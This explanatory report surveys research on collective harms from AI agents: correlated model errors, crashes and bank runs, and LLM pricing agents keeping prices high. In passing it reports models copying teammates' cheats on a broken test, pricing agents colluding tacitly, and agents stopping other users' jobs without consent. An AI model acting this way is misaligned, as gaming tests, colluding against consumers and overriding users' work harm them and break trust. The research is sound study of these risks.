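Not all models were susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This resistance may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All the tasks were programming problems with one broken test, so it is unclear how easily other forbidden behaviour spreads. But under the same rule, a susceptible model went from rarely cheating to nearly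 always cheating because of what its teammates had done.

### Why a million agents may count as two

Agents can make the same choice without seeing one another, as with the savings assistants that all misread the same accounts. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, each trader received a separate private signal, so a thousand agents that followed their signals would disagree. If the asset were good, about 700 would buy and 300 would sell. But agents that run on one model and read the same news may in effect receive the same signal, and then all thousand would buy or sell together.

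Hansen and Lee's experiment produced an example of such a shared error when they relabelled the signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad. Although they spelled out the odds as before, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision backwards, selling on good news and buying on bad. In a market full of agents using that model, all of them would have traded in the wrong direction. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as it had with the original labels.

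A standard formula from statistics shows how quickly shared error removes the benefit of numbers. Suppose N agents estimate the same quantity, and each estimate has an error with variance 1 (variance measures how widely errors spread around zero). If the errors are independent, the error of the average has variance 1/N. If any two errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the variance is

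(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.

This equals the variance from a smaller number of independent agents, namely

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If the correlation between agents' errors is ρ = 0.5, averaging a million agents reduces error about as much as averaging two independent ones. Half the variance of each error is common to all the agents, and averaging removes only the other half. The equivalent number of independent agents can never exceed 1/ρ, however many agents there are.

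| Average correlation of errors | 10 agents count as | 100 agents count as | A million agents count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect among ten agents, reduces a million to a hundred.

### How alike are the mistakes of different models?

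Copies of the same model make highly correlated choices. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model provided about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. Their joint market was right 67.6 per cent of the time, while one agent working alone was right 70.2 per cent.

Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from or contradicts the other. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. Nine independent judges with the same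 individual accuracy as the models should have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

Models from the same developer were only slightly more alike than models from different ones. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

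Researchers have found similar dependence in other tasks. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts of real events. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) includes 15 leading models answering difficult exam questions. Where a study gives only the correlation, the value in the last column comes from the formula above.

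| Study | What it compared | Error correlation | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* | 10 agents on one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 estimates from different small models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.74 to 0.82 | 1.2 |
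| *Hidden Clones* | 17 image models from 8 families | not given | 2.5 to 3.6 |
| *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* | 15 leading models | 0.38 | 2.4 |

Average correlation can also understate the chance that all the models fail at once, which is what matters for systemic risk. On an easier mix of questions, the 15 leading models had an average correlation of 0.46. From that figure, a standard statistical model predicts that all 15 would be wrong on about 0.1 per cent of questions, but they were all wrong on 3.3 per cent, about 30 times as many.

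*The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that the similarity arises because developers train their models on much of the same public internet, tune them with similar human feedback and build them on the same basic design.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs. Together with the music experiment, this suggests that progress in AI could make agents less inclined to copy one another but more likely to make the same mistakes independently.

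Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms ranked people at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the figure does not measure unfair exclusion. Kim and colleagues cite theoretical work in which about as many people are hired whether or not firms rank applicants similarly, and similar rankings give more choice to those with several offers.

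### How much of this similarity is real?

Forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even when the forecasters share no flaw. If two forecasters give every event a 60 per cent chance, both are 40 points too low when an event happens and 60 points too high when it doesn't. Their errors match perfectly, but they may have made the best forecasts anyone could. Some of the correlation in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* probably arises this way, because no forecaster can foresee everything.

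*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that researchers can only say models agree too much if they first decide how much independent models would agree. Even independent models will tend to get the same hard questions wrong. The estimated excess agreement can almost disappear depending on how researchers account for question difficulty and which models and questions they compare.

Kohli allowed for the difficulty of each item, measured by how much people disagreed about it. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7 per cent of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy, or about 14 per cent with a finer division. But items that are easy for people can be hard for all language models, and this method would count that difficulty as similarity between the models. This is arguably the right way to count it if the concern is synchronised failure, since the models would fail together either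 way.

People's judgments are also correlated. Kohli estimates that ten people would count as 4 to 6 independent judges on the same tasks, roughly twice the figure for the models. The gap between models and actual groups of people could be smaller, because the comparison favours people in two ways. Human opinion defined the right answers, and Kohli simulated each panel by drawing answers at random from the pool of 100, which leaves out anything that makes real colleagues or neighbours think alike.

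### Moving together for gain

Agents that use different models and cannot observe one another can still make the same choice if each thinks the others might. In the earlier example of the bank with 1,000 savers, moving $20,000 elsewhere might cost each saver $100 in lost interest. If all of them try to withdraw, only a quarter get their money out. Joining a run is then worth $5,000 on average, so withdrawing makes sense whenever the chance of a run exceeds 2 per cent. An assistant that puts the chance at 3 per cent should therefore order the transfer. If an alarming report leads every assistant to that estimate, they all order transfers and cause the run.

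The design of the agents affects how they handle such situations. In one experiment, which Sophia Kazinnik described in an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), programs that learned by trial and error showed a strong bias towards leaving early, while language models coped well under the same economic conditions.

*Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) analyses a game in which a choice succeeds only if most others choose the opposite, as when drivers try to take the quieter of two roads. A better model should give its users an advantage while few people have it, but the advantage shrinks as more people adopt it. If its users all tend to make the same choice, they can do worse than people with a weaker model. Adding some private randomness to their choices could restore the advantage, though each agent would then appear less decisive.

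Nagaraj and Lee show that agents' behavior can be correlated because they respond to one another, even if they don't share a model. In their mathematical model, each agent adds to its own activity a fraction λ of the average activity of the others. If each agent would do 1 unit alone, the average becomes 1/(1 − λ), which is 1.25 units when λ is 0.2 and 2.5 units when λ is 0.6.

A constant λ raises activity but does not by itself make a large population's behaviour unpredictable. The danger comes if λ rises under stress because agents pay more attention to one another. A rise from 0.2 to 0.6 would double everyone's activity at once, even if every agent ran on a different model and its own circumstances had not changed. People often rely on others more when they are rushed or unsure, and agents might do the same, but Nagaraj and Lee call this a conjecture that no experiment has tested.

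## Could AI agents set off a market crash or a bank run?

AI agents could deepen a market crash or speed up a bank run, but nobody has yet traced either event to them. Simpler trading programs have already made crashes worse by following similar rules at the same time. Evidence about AI agents comes mostly from simulations and theory, which suggest the clearest danger is that they could deepen a fast crash.

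### How a fire sale feeds on itself

In a fire sale, falling prices cause investors to sell, and their sales lower prices further. Many investors limit their risk with a fixed rule. One might sell half its shares after losing 15 per cent, and another might sell some whenever prices become more volatile. A fund that borrowed to buy shares may also have to sell some when they lose value, because its lender demands cash. Bad news lowers prices enough to trigger some of these sales. They exceed what buyers will take at the current price, so the price drops again and triggers more sales.

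Suppose investors with such rules sell $600 million of shares for each 1 per cent that the market falls, and each $1 billion of sales lowers the market by another 1 per cent. Bad news then cuts share prices by 2 per cent.

| Stage | Fall in prices | Sales that this fall triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news | 2.00% | $1.20 billion |
| First round of sales | 1.20% | $0.72 billion |
| Second round | 0.72% | $0.43 billion |
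| Third round | 0.43% | $0.26 billion |
| All later rounds | 0.65% | |
| Total | 5.00% | |

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, gives the total as

total fall = first fall / (1 − κ),

where κ (kappa) is the further fall that each 1 per cent fall brings about. Here κ is 0.6, so the total is 2/0.4, or 5 per cent. If half as many investors again adopted the rules, κ would be 0.9 and the total would be 20 per cent. If twice as many did, κ would be 1.2, and each round would be larger than the last until new buyers appeared or the exchange stopped trading. An investor who adopts a risk rule therefore gains some protection but makes everyone else's losses in a crash slightly larger.

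Trading by formula or computer led many investors to make similar trades at once long before AI agents existed. In October 1987, investors held $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under a strategy called portfolio insurance, which meant selling by formula as prices fell. The Dow Jones index of US shares fell 22.6 per cent on 19 October. In August 2007, funds that chose shares by computer and held similar positions cut those positions at the same time.

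The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes a milder recent case. Hedge funds often borrow heavily to follow similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. The Bank's market intelligence suggests that some cut their positions and so helped push up French borrowing costs, though the effect on other markets was limited.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

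On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4 per cent, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Some shares in large companies briefly traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their level moments earlier.

That September, the two US market regulators concluded that the trouble began when a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tracking the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect its other investments. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, but the program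 took 20 minutes.

The program sold so quickly because it treated heavy trading as a sign of healthy demand. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts but did not want to keep them, so they sold them to one another. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. If two firms pass 1,000 contracts back and forth ten times, they create a volume of 10,000 even though no new investor has bought any. A program that aims for 9 per cent of volume would respond by selling another 900.

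A five-second pause in futures trading helped prices steady. But by then many firms' systems had stopped quoting prices for individual shares, a normal precaution when prices move strangely. With so few buyers left, some sell orders matched token offers to buy at a penny, which nobody had expected to honour.

People still disagree about how much each part contributed to the crash. The exchange that hosted the futures trading objected that the large order was a legitimate hedge and made up less than 9 per cent of trading volume while it was being carried out. In a 2017 study, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. This suggests that their ordinary behaviour was dangerous in unusual conditions, even without a malfunction. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from a house near London, with placing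 large orders and cancelling them to mislead others. Sarao pleaded guilty the next year, but researchers disagree about whether this deliberate manipulation contributed much to the crash.

The trading programs of 2010 did not share a model, and most followed simple rules. In a speech titled *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, US Federal Reserve governor Cook (2026) contrasts such rigid programs with newer ones that learn from experience, adapt to market conditions and analyse text. A more capable agent might have detected that its sales were moving the price and sold more slowly. But agents that can read the news may react to the same story at once, which the older programs could not do.

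### A simulated market with AI wealth advisers

Kohli's paper simulates AI agents that manage the savings of ordinary investors. Each agent forms a view of how shares will perform, chooses a portfolio, runs a daily risk check and trades at once. Half the agents use a volatility target. For a client who normally keeps 60 per cent of their savings in shares, the target is 12 per cent a year, so the agent sells half the shares if the portfolio's volatility rises to 24 per cent. Thirty per cent of the agents sell half the client's shares after a loss of 15 per cent. Clients also consult their agents more often after large market moves, which prompts more trading.

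Kohli measures a "tail loss", the five-day fall in share prices from the agents' own trading that is exceeded only 1 per cent of the time. It is 0.62 per cent when agents manage 1 per cent of the market, 1.41 per cent when they manage 5 per cent, and 2.16 per cent when they manage 15 per cent. Doubling the agents' share raises the tail loss by a little under 40 per cent.

Tail losses are between 1.47 and 1.90 times as large with the always-on agents as with a robo-adviser, an older kind of automated adviser that acts on the same views but reviews each client only once every 21 trading days. Clients' reviews fall on different days, which spreads out the selling. These ratios are rough estimates because they average only three simulated histories. When agents manage 5 per cent of the market, the ratio is 1.82, with a margin of error from 1.03 to 2.61.

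Market-wide tail losses did not rise when more agents relied on the same few AI models. Dividing the clients equally among ten providers barely changed these losses, while giving agents different thresholds for their risk rules cut them by about half. Concentration does make agents' views less independent. In September 2026, one provider accounted for 80.5 per cent of chatbot use worldwide, and Kohli calculates that at this level the views of any number of agents count as about two independent opinions.

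Agents' opinions mostly concern which shares to prefer. If a million agents decide that one retailer will do better than another, they buy the first and sell the second. Both prices may move too far, but the market as a whole barely changes. A risk rule instead makes agents hold less of everything, and because they all measure volatility in the same way, many sell on the same days. In the simulation, making agents trade more boldly on their opinions increased the price distortions between individual shares by about a third but left market-wide losses roughly the same.

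Concentration does matter when only one provider makes a mistake. Kohli gave some agents an overly pessimistic reading of the news for five days. The error lowered the market by up to 1.05 per cent when it affected a provider with 80 per cent of clients, and by 0.19 per cent when it affected one of ten equal providers. When every provider made the error, the market fell by about 1.2 per cent however the clients were divided.

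### What the agents would have done in past crashes

Kohli also replayed seven periods of market stress, adding agents that held 10 per cent of the market.

| Episode | Fall without agents | Change in the fall with agents | Most that agents lowered prices at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, collapse of a large hedge fund | 25.3% | 2.5 points deeper | 5.6% |
| 2000–01, dot-com crash | 26.3% | 1.1 points deeper | 3.5% |
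| 2008, global financial crisis | 67.8% | 1.5 points shallower | 6.0% |
| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | 1.8 points deeper | 3.4% |
| 2018, volatility shocks | 23.2% | 0.9 points deeper (uncertain) | 3.1% |
| 2020, COVID | 39.7% | 8.6 points deeper | 9.4% |
| 2022, slow decline | 17.8% | 0.2 points shallower (uncertain) | 2.1% |

The largest effect is in the crash of 2020, where agents add 8.58 percentage points to the fall, bringing it to about 48 per cent. In the 2008 crash, the agents sell early and buy again as volatility subsides, before prices reach their lowest point. This makes the early decline worse but the final low slightly less deep. The danger in this model is therefore greatest when prices fall too fast for volatility to settle.

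These figures describe an index of 20 large companies with equal weights, not the whole market, and the model combines measurements with assumptions.

| Part of the model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Share returns before agents trade | Real daily returns, 1990 to 2022 |
| Market shares of AI providers | Measured chatbot use and business spending |
| How alike different models' views are | An estimate from another study's simulated market |
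| How far sales lower prices | A standard rule based on past trading |
| How much agents trade | Set close to the trading of real households |
| Agents' share of the market | Assumed, from 1 to 15 per cent |
| Proportion of agents that use each risk rule | Assumed |
| How quickly agents trade | Assumed to be immediate |
| Response of other investors | Mostly left out |

The crash results depend most on inputs that are assumed. Professional investors use volatility targets and loss limits, but there is no large body of data on what AI advisers do. If only a tenth of them used such rules, or if their makers chose varied settings, the extra losses would presumably be much smaller. Other investors could also reduce the losses by buying shares that agents had made too cheap, or increase them by anticipating the agents' sales and selling first.

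The rule for price changes also limits the damage, because selling four times as much lowers the price only twice as far, so each further sale lowers it by less. Kohli tried a version in which the price fell in proportion to sales and every agent used a risk rule. Tail losses then rose from 3.1 per cent when agents held 5 per cent of the market to 10.5 per cent when they held 20 per cent. Even in that version, the estimated κ was only 0.06, which would add about 6 per cent to an initial fall. Most of the damage in the model seems to come from many agents responding to the same signal at once, and only a small part from falling prices triggering further sales.

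### Speculators that exploit trend followers

Kohli's agents follow rules that their makers chose. Other researchers have studied whether trading agents could learn to destabilise a market because doing so is profitable.

Trend followers are investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, a habit economists call positive feedback. In 1990, De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed that rational speculators may make the resulting price swings larger. Suppose good news raises the true value of a share from $100 to $102. Speculators who know this could bid the price up to $102 and stop. If they bid it up to $105 instead, trend followers notice the rise and push the price to $110. The speculators sell to them on the way up, and when the price eventually returns to $102, a trend follower who bought at $108 has lost $6.

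This is hard for competing speculators to sustain because each wants to sell just before the others do, and early selling ends the rise before many trend followers have joined. It works better if the speculators all hold off on selling. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors.

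Coordination of this kind need not involve messages or a human conspiracy. In a 2025 working paper with Yan Ji, Dou and Goldstein simulated informed traders as programs that learned by trial and error. The programs came to trade less aggressively than competitive traders normally would, and earned higher profits, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate. This could happen in two ways. Some programs learned that when one traded aggressively, the others did too, which reduced everyone's profits. Others had lost money on aggressive trades through bad luck early in their training, and never tried them often enough again to discover that they were profitable.

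*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives the 1990 result for learning agents on an exchange where a formula sets the prices. The outcome can tip from one pattern to another, and the habits agents settle into depend on where they start. Two markets with identical agents could therefore behave quite differently. The paper also finds a threshold beyond which market makers, the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell, withdraw. Once they leave, a slight improvement in conditions does not bring them back.

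These results come from simplified markets. Real speculators face rivals who can spot the pattern, and trend followers may change their habits after losing money. Regulators also prohibit manipulation, though such a ban is harder to apply when a program discovered the strategy and its owner never asked for it.

### Could agents empty a bank?

An AI agent might move deposits because another bank pays more interest, or because it detects signs that the current bank is in trouble. Withdrawals made for higher interest can cause trouble at a healthy bank, and agents that detect the trouble can then make it worse by withdrawing more.

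A hypothetical bank has $50 million in deposits, of which it keeps $5 million in cash and has lent out the rest. It pays savers 0.5 per cent, although they could earn 4 per cent elsewhere. A customer with $20,000 would gain $700 a year by moving, but many people never get round to it. If agents moved the money for them, the bank would have to raise its own rate to 4 per cent or let the deposits go. Raising the rate would cost another $1.75 million a year. If its loans earn 6 per cent, its income after interest would fall from $2.45 million to $0.7 million, before staff costs. If it let the deposits go instead, withdrawals of only a tenth of them would use up all its cash.

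A customer's agent that moves deposits only to earn more interest could help start a bank run. If such withdrawals leave a bank short of cash or force it to suddenly pay much more for deposits, it may look unsafe to agents that watch for distress. Deposit insurance reduces the danger because it protects American savers up to $250,000 per bank, which gives them little reason to flee a failing one. But it does not stop their agents from moving money to get a better rate, and many businesses hold far more than the insured amount.

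Fast bank runs already happen without AI. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023 and were expected to withdraw more than $100 billion the next day, together about 85 per cent of its deposits. The bank had not prepared to borrow enough from the Federal Reserve at short notice, and regulators closed it on 10 March. AI agents could give banks even less time to respond, and a few hours can determine whether a sound bank gets an emergency loan.

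Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who led its review of that failure, warned about this in a speech on 16 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he said an agent could move a customer's savings on its own as soon as it found a better rate or saw that a bank was struggling, so banks and their supervisors would have to react faster. Large banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without proof that the customers had authorised them. Barr was also concerned that legitimate agents could overwhelm the usual safeguards by acting so fast, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026).

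Other experts consider a large run of this kind unlikely in the near future. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and customers' inertia make it hard for an agent to move all consumers' deposits out of their banks. Inertia is a strong obstacle for now because people must first decide to give an agent access to their money. After that it offers little protection, because the agent is designed to move money without further effort from the customer. A run also does not require all consumers to move their deposits. The invented bank would run out of cash if agents controlled 10 per cent of its deposits and moved them on the same day. A bank with more cash, or one that could borrow quickly, would survive that.

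### Would agents be calmer than people?

Agents might also make markets steadier. People sometimes sell out of fear or buy because others are getting rich, and software doesn't have to do either. Cook makes this case using Hansen and Lee's experiment, in which language models followed their own information more often than finance professionals did. Cook suggests there could be fewer bubbles if agents behave the same way in real markets.

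But other simulations find that AI traders can produce bubbles. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) concludes that they pick up human investors' habits of thought from their training text. They may also act on those habits more consistently. People who expect shares to rise often don't act on that belief, so surveys find only a weak link between what small investors say they believe and what they own. AI traders don't hold back in this way, so their mistaken beliefs fully affect their trades.

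One of those habits is expecting recent trends to continue. Kohli cites a 2024 study in which language models' forecasts of share returns relied on recent returns about three times as strongly as people's forecasts did. Such agents would follow trends, and so might be the ones that cleverer speculators exploit. *Dissecting AI Trading* also finds that changing the agents' instructions changes these patterns and the stability of the simulated market, so stability may depend more on how firms set up the agents than on the underlying model.

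Fire sales can happen even if agents don't panic. The portfolio insurance formulas of 1987 called for sales automatically as prices fell. An agent that sells half its client's shares after a 15 per cent loss is carrying out a sensible instruction, and so is one that moves uninsured savings because it correctly judges that others are about to do so. To steady a market, agents would have to buy when others are selling, which requires spare money, confidence in their estimate of what shares are worth, and clients who will tolerate further losses.

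*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that wide use of AI makes prices reflect information more accurately but increases the risk of extreme losses, because many traders act on the same signals. If that is right, markets could stay calm for several years before a crash, so a quiet period would be weak evidence that agents had made them safer.

### What regulators have seen so far

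Barr said in the November speech that traders were not yet using generative AI widely for autonomous trading. If they did, traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data might respond to news in similar ways. A flaw in those models, or false information fed to them, could then disrupt a whole market. Barr also warned that programs that learn for themselves could manipulate markets.

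British officials have raised similar concerns. Jonathan Hall sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports Hall's view that trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. The committee's November assessment also considered what might happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information or to one another (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

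The summary of the Bank's own report puts more weight on other dangers. It says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them, but it links this mainly to cyberattacks, operational failures and dependence on the same technology providers. The US Federal Reserve's contacts have similar priorities. In its November survey, 87 per cent of them named AI as a significant risk to the financial system. Reuters reports that they pointed to cyberattacks, complicated borrowing by AI companies, and a fall in share prices if AI profits disappoint, so the 87 per cent figure does not measure concern about trading agents or bank runs.

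Many people already use AI for financial advice. A Lloyds Banking Group report cited in *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that 56 per cent of British adults had used AI in the previous year to help manage their money. In a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors, which Kohli cites, 62 per cent used AI tools for investment decisions, but only 22 per cent used them to help with decisions about their whole portfolio. Most of these people presumably still place their own orders. Similar advice could lead them to similar trades, but some would ignore it and the rest would act over hours or days.

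If people hand trading over to AI agents, the effect may be hard to see in the figures that regulators usually follow. In Kohli's simulated market, annual volatility was 19.5 per cent without agents and 19.7 per cent when agents managed 15 per cent of all shares, even though the worst five-day losses grew considerably.

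## What other collective harms have been shown or modelled?

Outside finance and the labour market, researchers have studied four ways agents could cause harm together. Pricing software can keep prices high even when the sellers never agreed to do so. Agents that share a resource can waste it, and teams of agents can neglect dangers that a single agent would have dealt with. Home devices that all respond to the same electricity price can overload the local grid. Only high prices and grid overloads have evidence from outside the laboratory, and most of that evidence involves simpler software than today's AI agents. A fifth harm, an unplanned system for scoring citizens, has been described only in a written scenario.

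### How prices can stay high without an agreement

Suppose two petrol stations on the same road each set a price every morning. The table gives one station's profit for the day.

| This station charges | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| The high price | $1,000 | $200 |
| The low price | $1,600 | $600 |

On any one day, the low price earns more whatever the rival does. Two stations that thought only about today would both charge it and earn $600 each. But they compete again tomorrow. Suppose both start with the high price, and any cut leads to two days of low prices at both stations before they go back up. A station that undercuts gains $600 on the first day but loses $400 on each of the next two, leaving it $200 worse off. So neither station undercuts, and drivers keep paying the high price even though the owners have never spoken.

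Economists call this a reward-punishment scheme. It works only if sellers can see each other's prices and care enough about later profits. If a station valued a dollar earned tomorrow at less than about 82 cents today, and discounted the day after at the same rate, it would undercut anyway.

Programs can learn such schemes on their own. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers that used Q-learning, which learns by trial and error how much each choice earns in the long run. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, the others punished it by lowering theirs for a limited time, then gradually returned to the high price. This also happened when sellers had different costs and when the number of sellers changed.

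Firms had reasons not to use such programs, which need long and costly training and are easy for competitors to exploit. Language models avoid the first problem because their developers have already trained them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, therefore repeated the test with two sellers, each using a GPT-4 agent to set its price for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, along with its own sales and profits, and left notes for its next turn. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or that its rival was also an AI.

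In the version of this market where a unit costs $1, the paper's demand formula gives a competitive price of about $1.47. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge about $1.93 and sell 23 per cent fewer units. The agents quickly settled above the competitive price, and a small change in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. Agents told repeatedly that profit mattered most charged more than agents told that undercutting a rival usually sells more, and their total profits were close to a monopolist's.

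To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so the concern about price wars in its notes was at least part of the cause. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several rounds. An August 2026 revision of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. Human managers may behave similarly. In a 2024 study cited by Fish and colleagues, managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while others undercut more often and earned less.

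### Does the result survive outside simple markets?

The laboratory markets have a few sellers, an unchanging product and customers who respond only to price. Real markets are more complicated, and experiments from 2026 show that fairly small changes can remove the effect.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that identical language-model agents charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10 per cent when some agents were more patient than others, and to 7 per cent when they had access to different data. Adding sellers also brought the high prices down, as did having language models compete against Q-learning programs. But using a larger and a smaller model together kept prices high, because one led and the other followed. Fish and colleagues, by contrast, report that their result holds when the firms use different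 kinds of pricing agents. Variety among sellers may therefore help keep prices down, but a regulator could not rely on it.

How a firm connects the model to the market also matters. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a market where every customer buys from the cheapest seller, which should push prices down almost to cost. They first tested seven standard learning programs in all 28 possible pairings, and 25 ended near the competitive price. This weakens the case that learning programs in general drift towards high prices.

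Language models could still avoid that competition. They kept prices high when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and named a new price every round, but moved towards the competitive price when they received only a summary and chose a range of prices to use over the next 25 rounds. In some mixed markets, one agent set a high price and the other learned to stay just below it. The first then made occasional brief price cuts to win some sales, and both sellers kept their prices above cost. An inspector who checked only the model and its instructions could not have predicted these differences.

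The harm can even reverse in more realistic settings. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) presents evidence that prices may be lower when algorithms both set prices and bid for advertising space. A plausible reason is that sellers' algorithms can also learn to bid less against each other for adverts, so sellers have lower costs to pass on to customers.

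The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. According to a survey, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), margins rose by 28 per cent in places with two competing stations when both adopted the software. Stations with no local competitor showed no such rise. If the software had simply been better at judging what drivers would pay, those stations should have gained too, so weaker competition is the more likely explanation.

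That software predates language-model agents, and according to the survey, researchers still dispute how large the threat is in other markets. But Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have started to use generative AI for pricing, and that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010. They also cite a 2026 study in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This is weaker evidence than the petrol station comparison, because firms that adopt AI pricing may differ from the rest in other ways.

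### When every user has a separate agent

Agents can also leave all their own users worse off, whereas competing sellers gain from high prices. Suppose four people share a computing budget of 100 units, and each has a job that needs 40. If each person's agent starts its job at the same time and they split the budget equally, every job stops at 25 units and nobody gets a result. A single agent working for all four would finish two of the jobs.

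*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five recent models on 77 scenarios across four simulated settings of this kind. It compared one agent serving every user with a group of agents each serving a different user. No agent was hostile, and one agent could handle any single request.

In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. In one scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens but the budget is 100 million. In the second, four programmers each want a correction included in a software release, but there isn't enough testing capacity to check them all before the deadline. The third is a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient means moving someone else's routine appointment. In the fourth, people share a food order, restaurant reservation or trip, and one of them has a special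 request, such as eating early because of medication.

The table shows the results for two Claude models in the first three settings, when the separate agents could message one another.

| Setting | Measure of success | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
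| Software release | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and the other patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, a single agent met the special request about twice as often as a group did. Groups that could not exchange messages did far worse with the computing budget, reaching 7 per cent of the best value with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5. But in the clinic, such groups usually did as well or better, probably because the agents could still read shared patient notes.

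The agents failed in different ways. In the computing budget scenario, many agents in larger groups did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in groups of 4 to 10 per cent in groups of 16. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per trial. Trials with this kind of interference usually scored higher than other trials of the same scenario, so a group can score well even when its agents treat individual users badly.

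Timing was a large part of the problem in the shared orders. The user's agent nearly always passed on the special request, but the agent placing the order had received the message by the time it ordered in only 47 to 67 per cent of trials. It met the request 56 to 68 per cent of the time when it had received the message, compared with 19 to 36 per cent when it had not.

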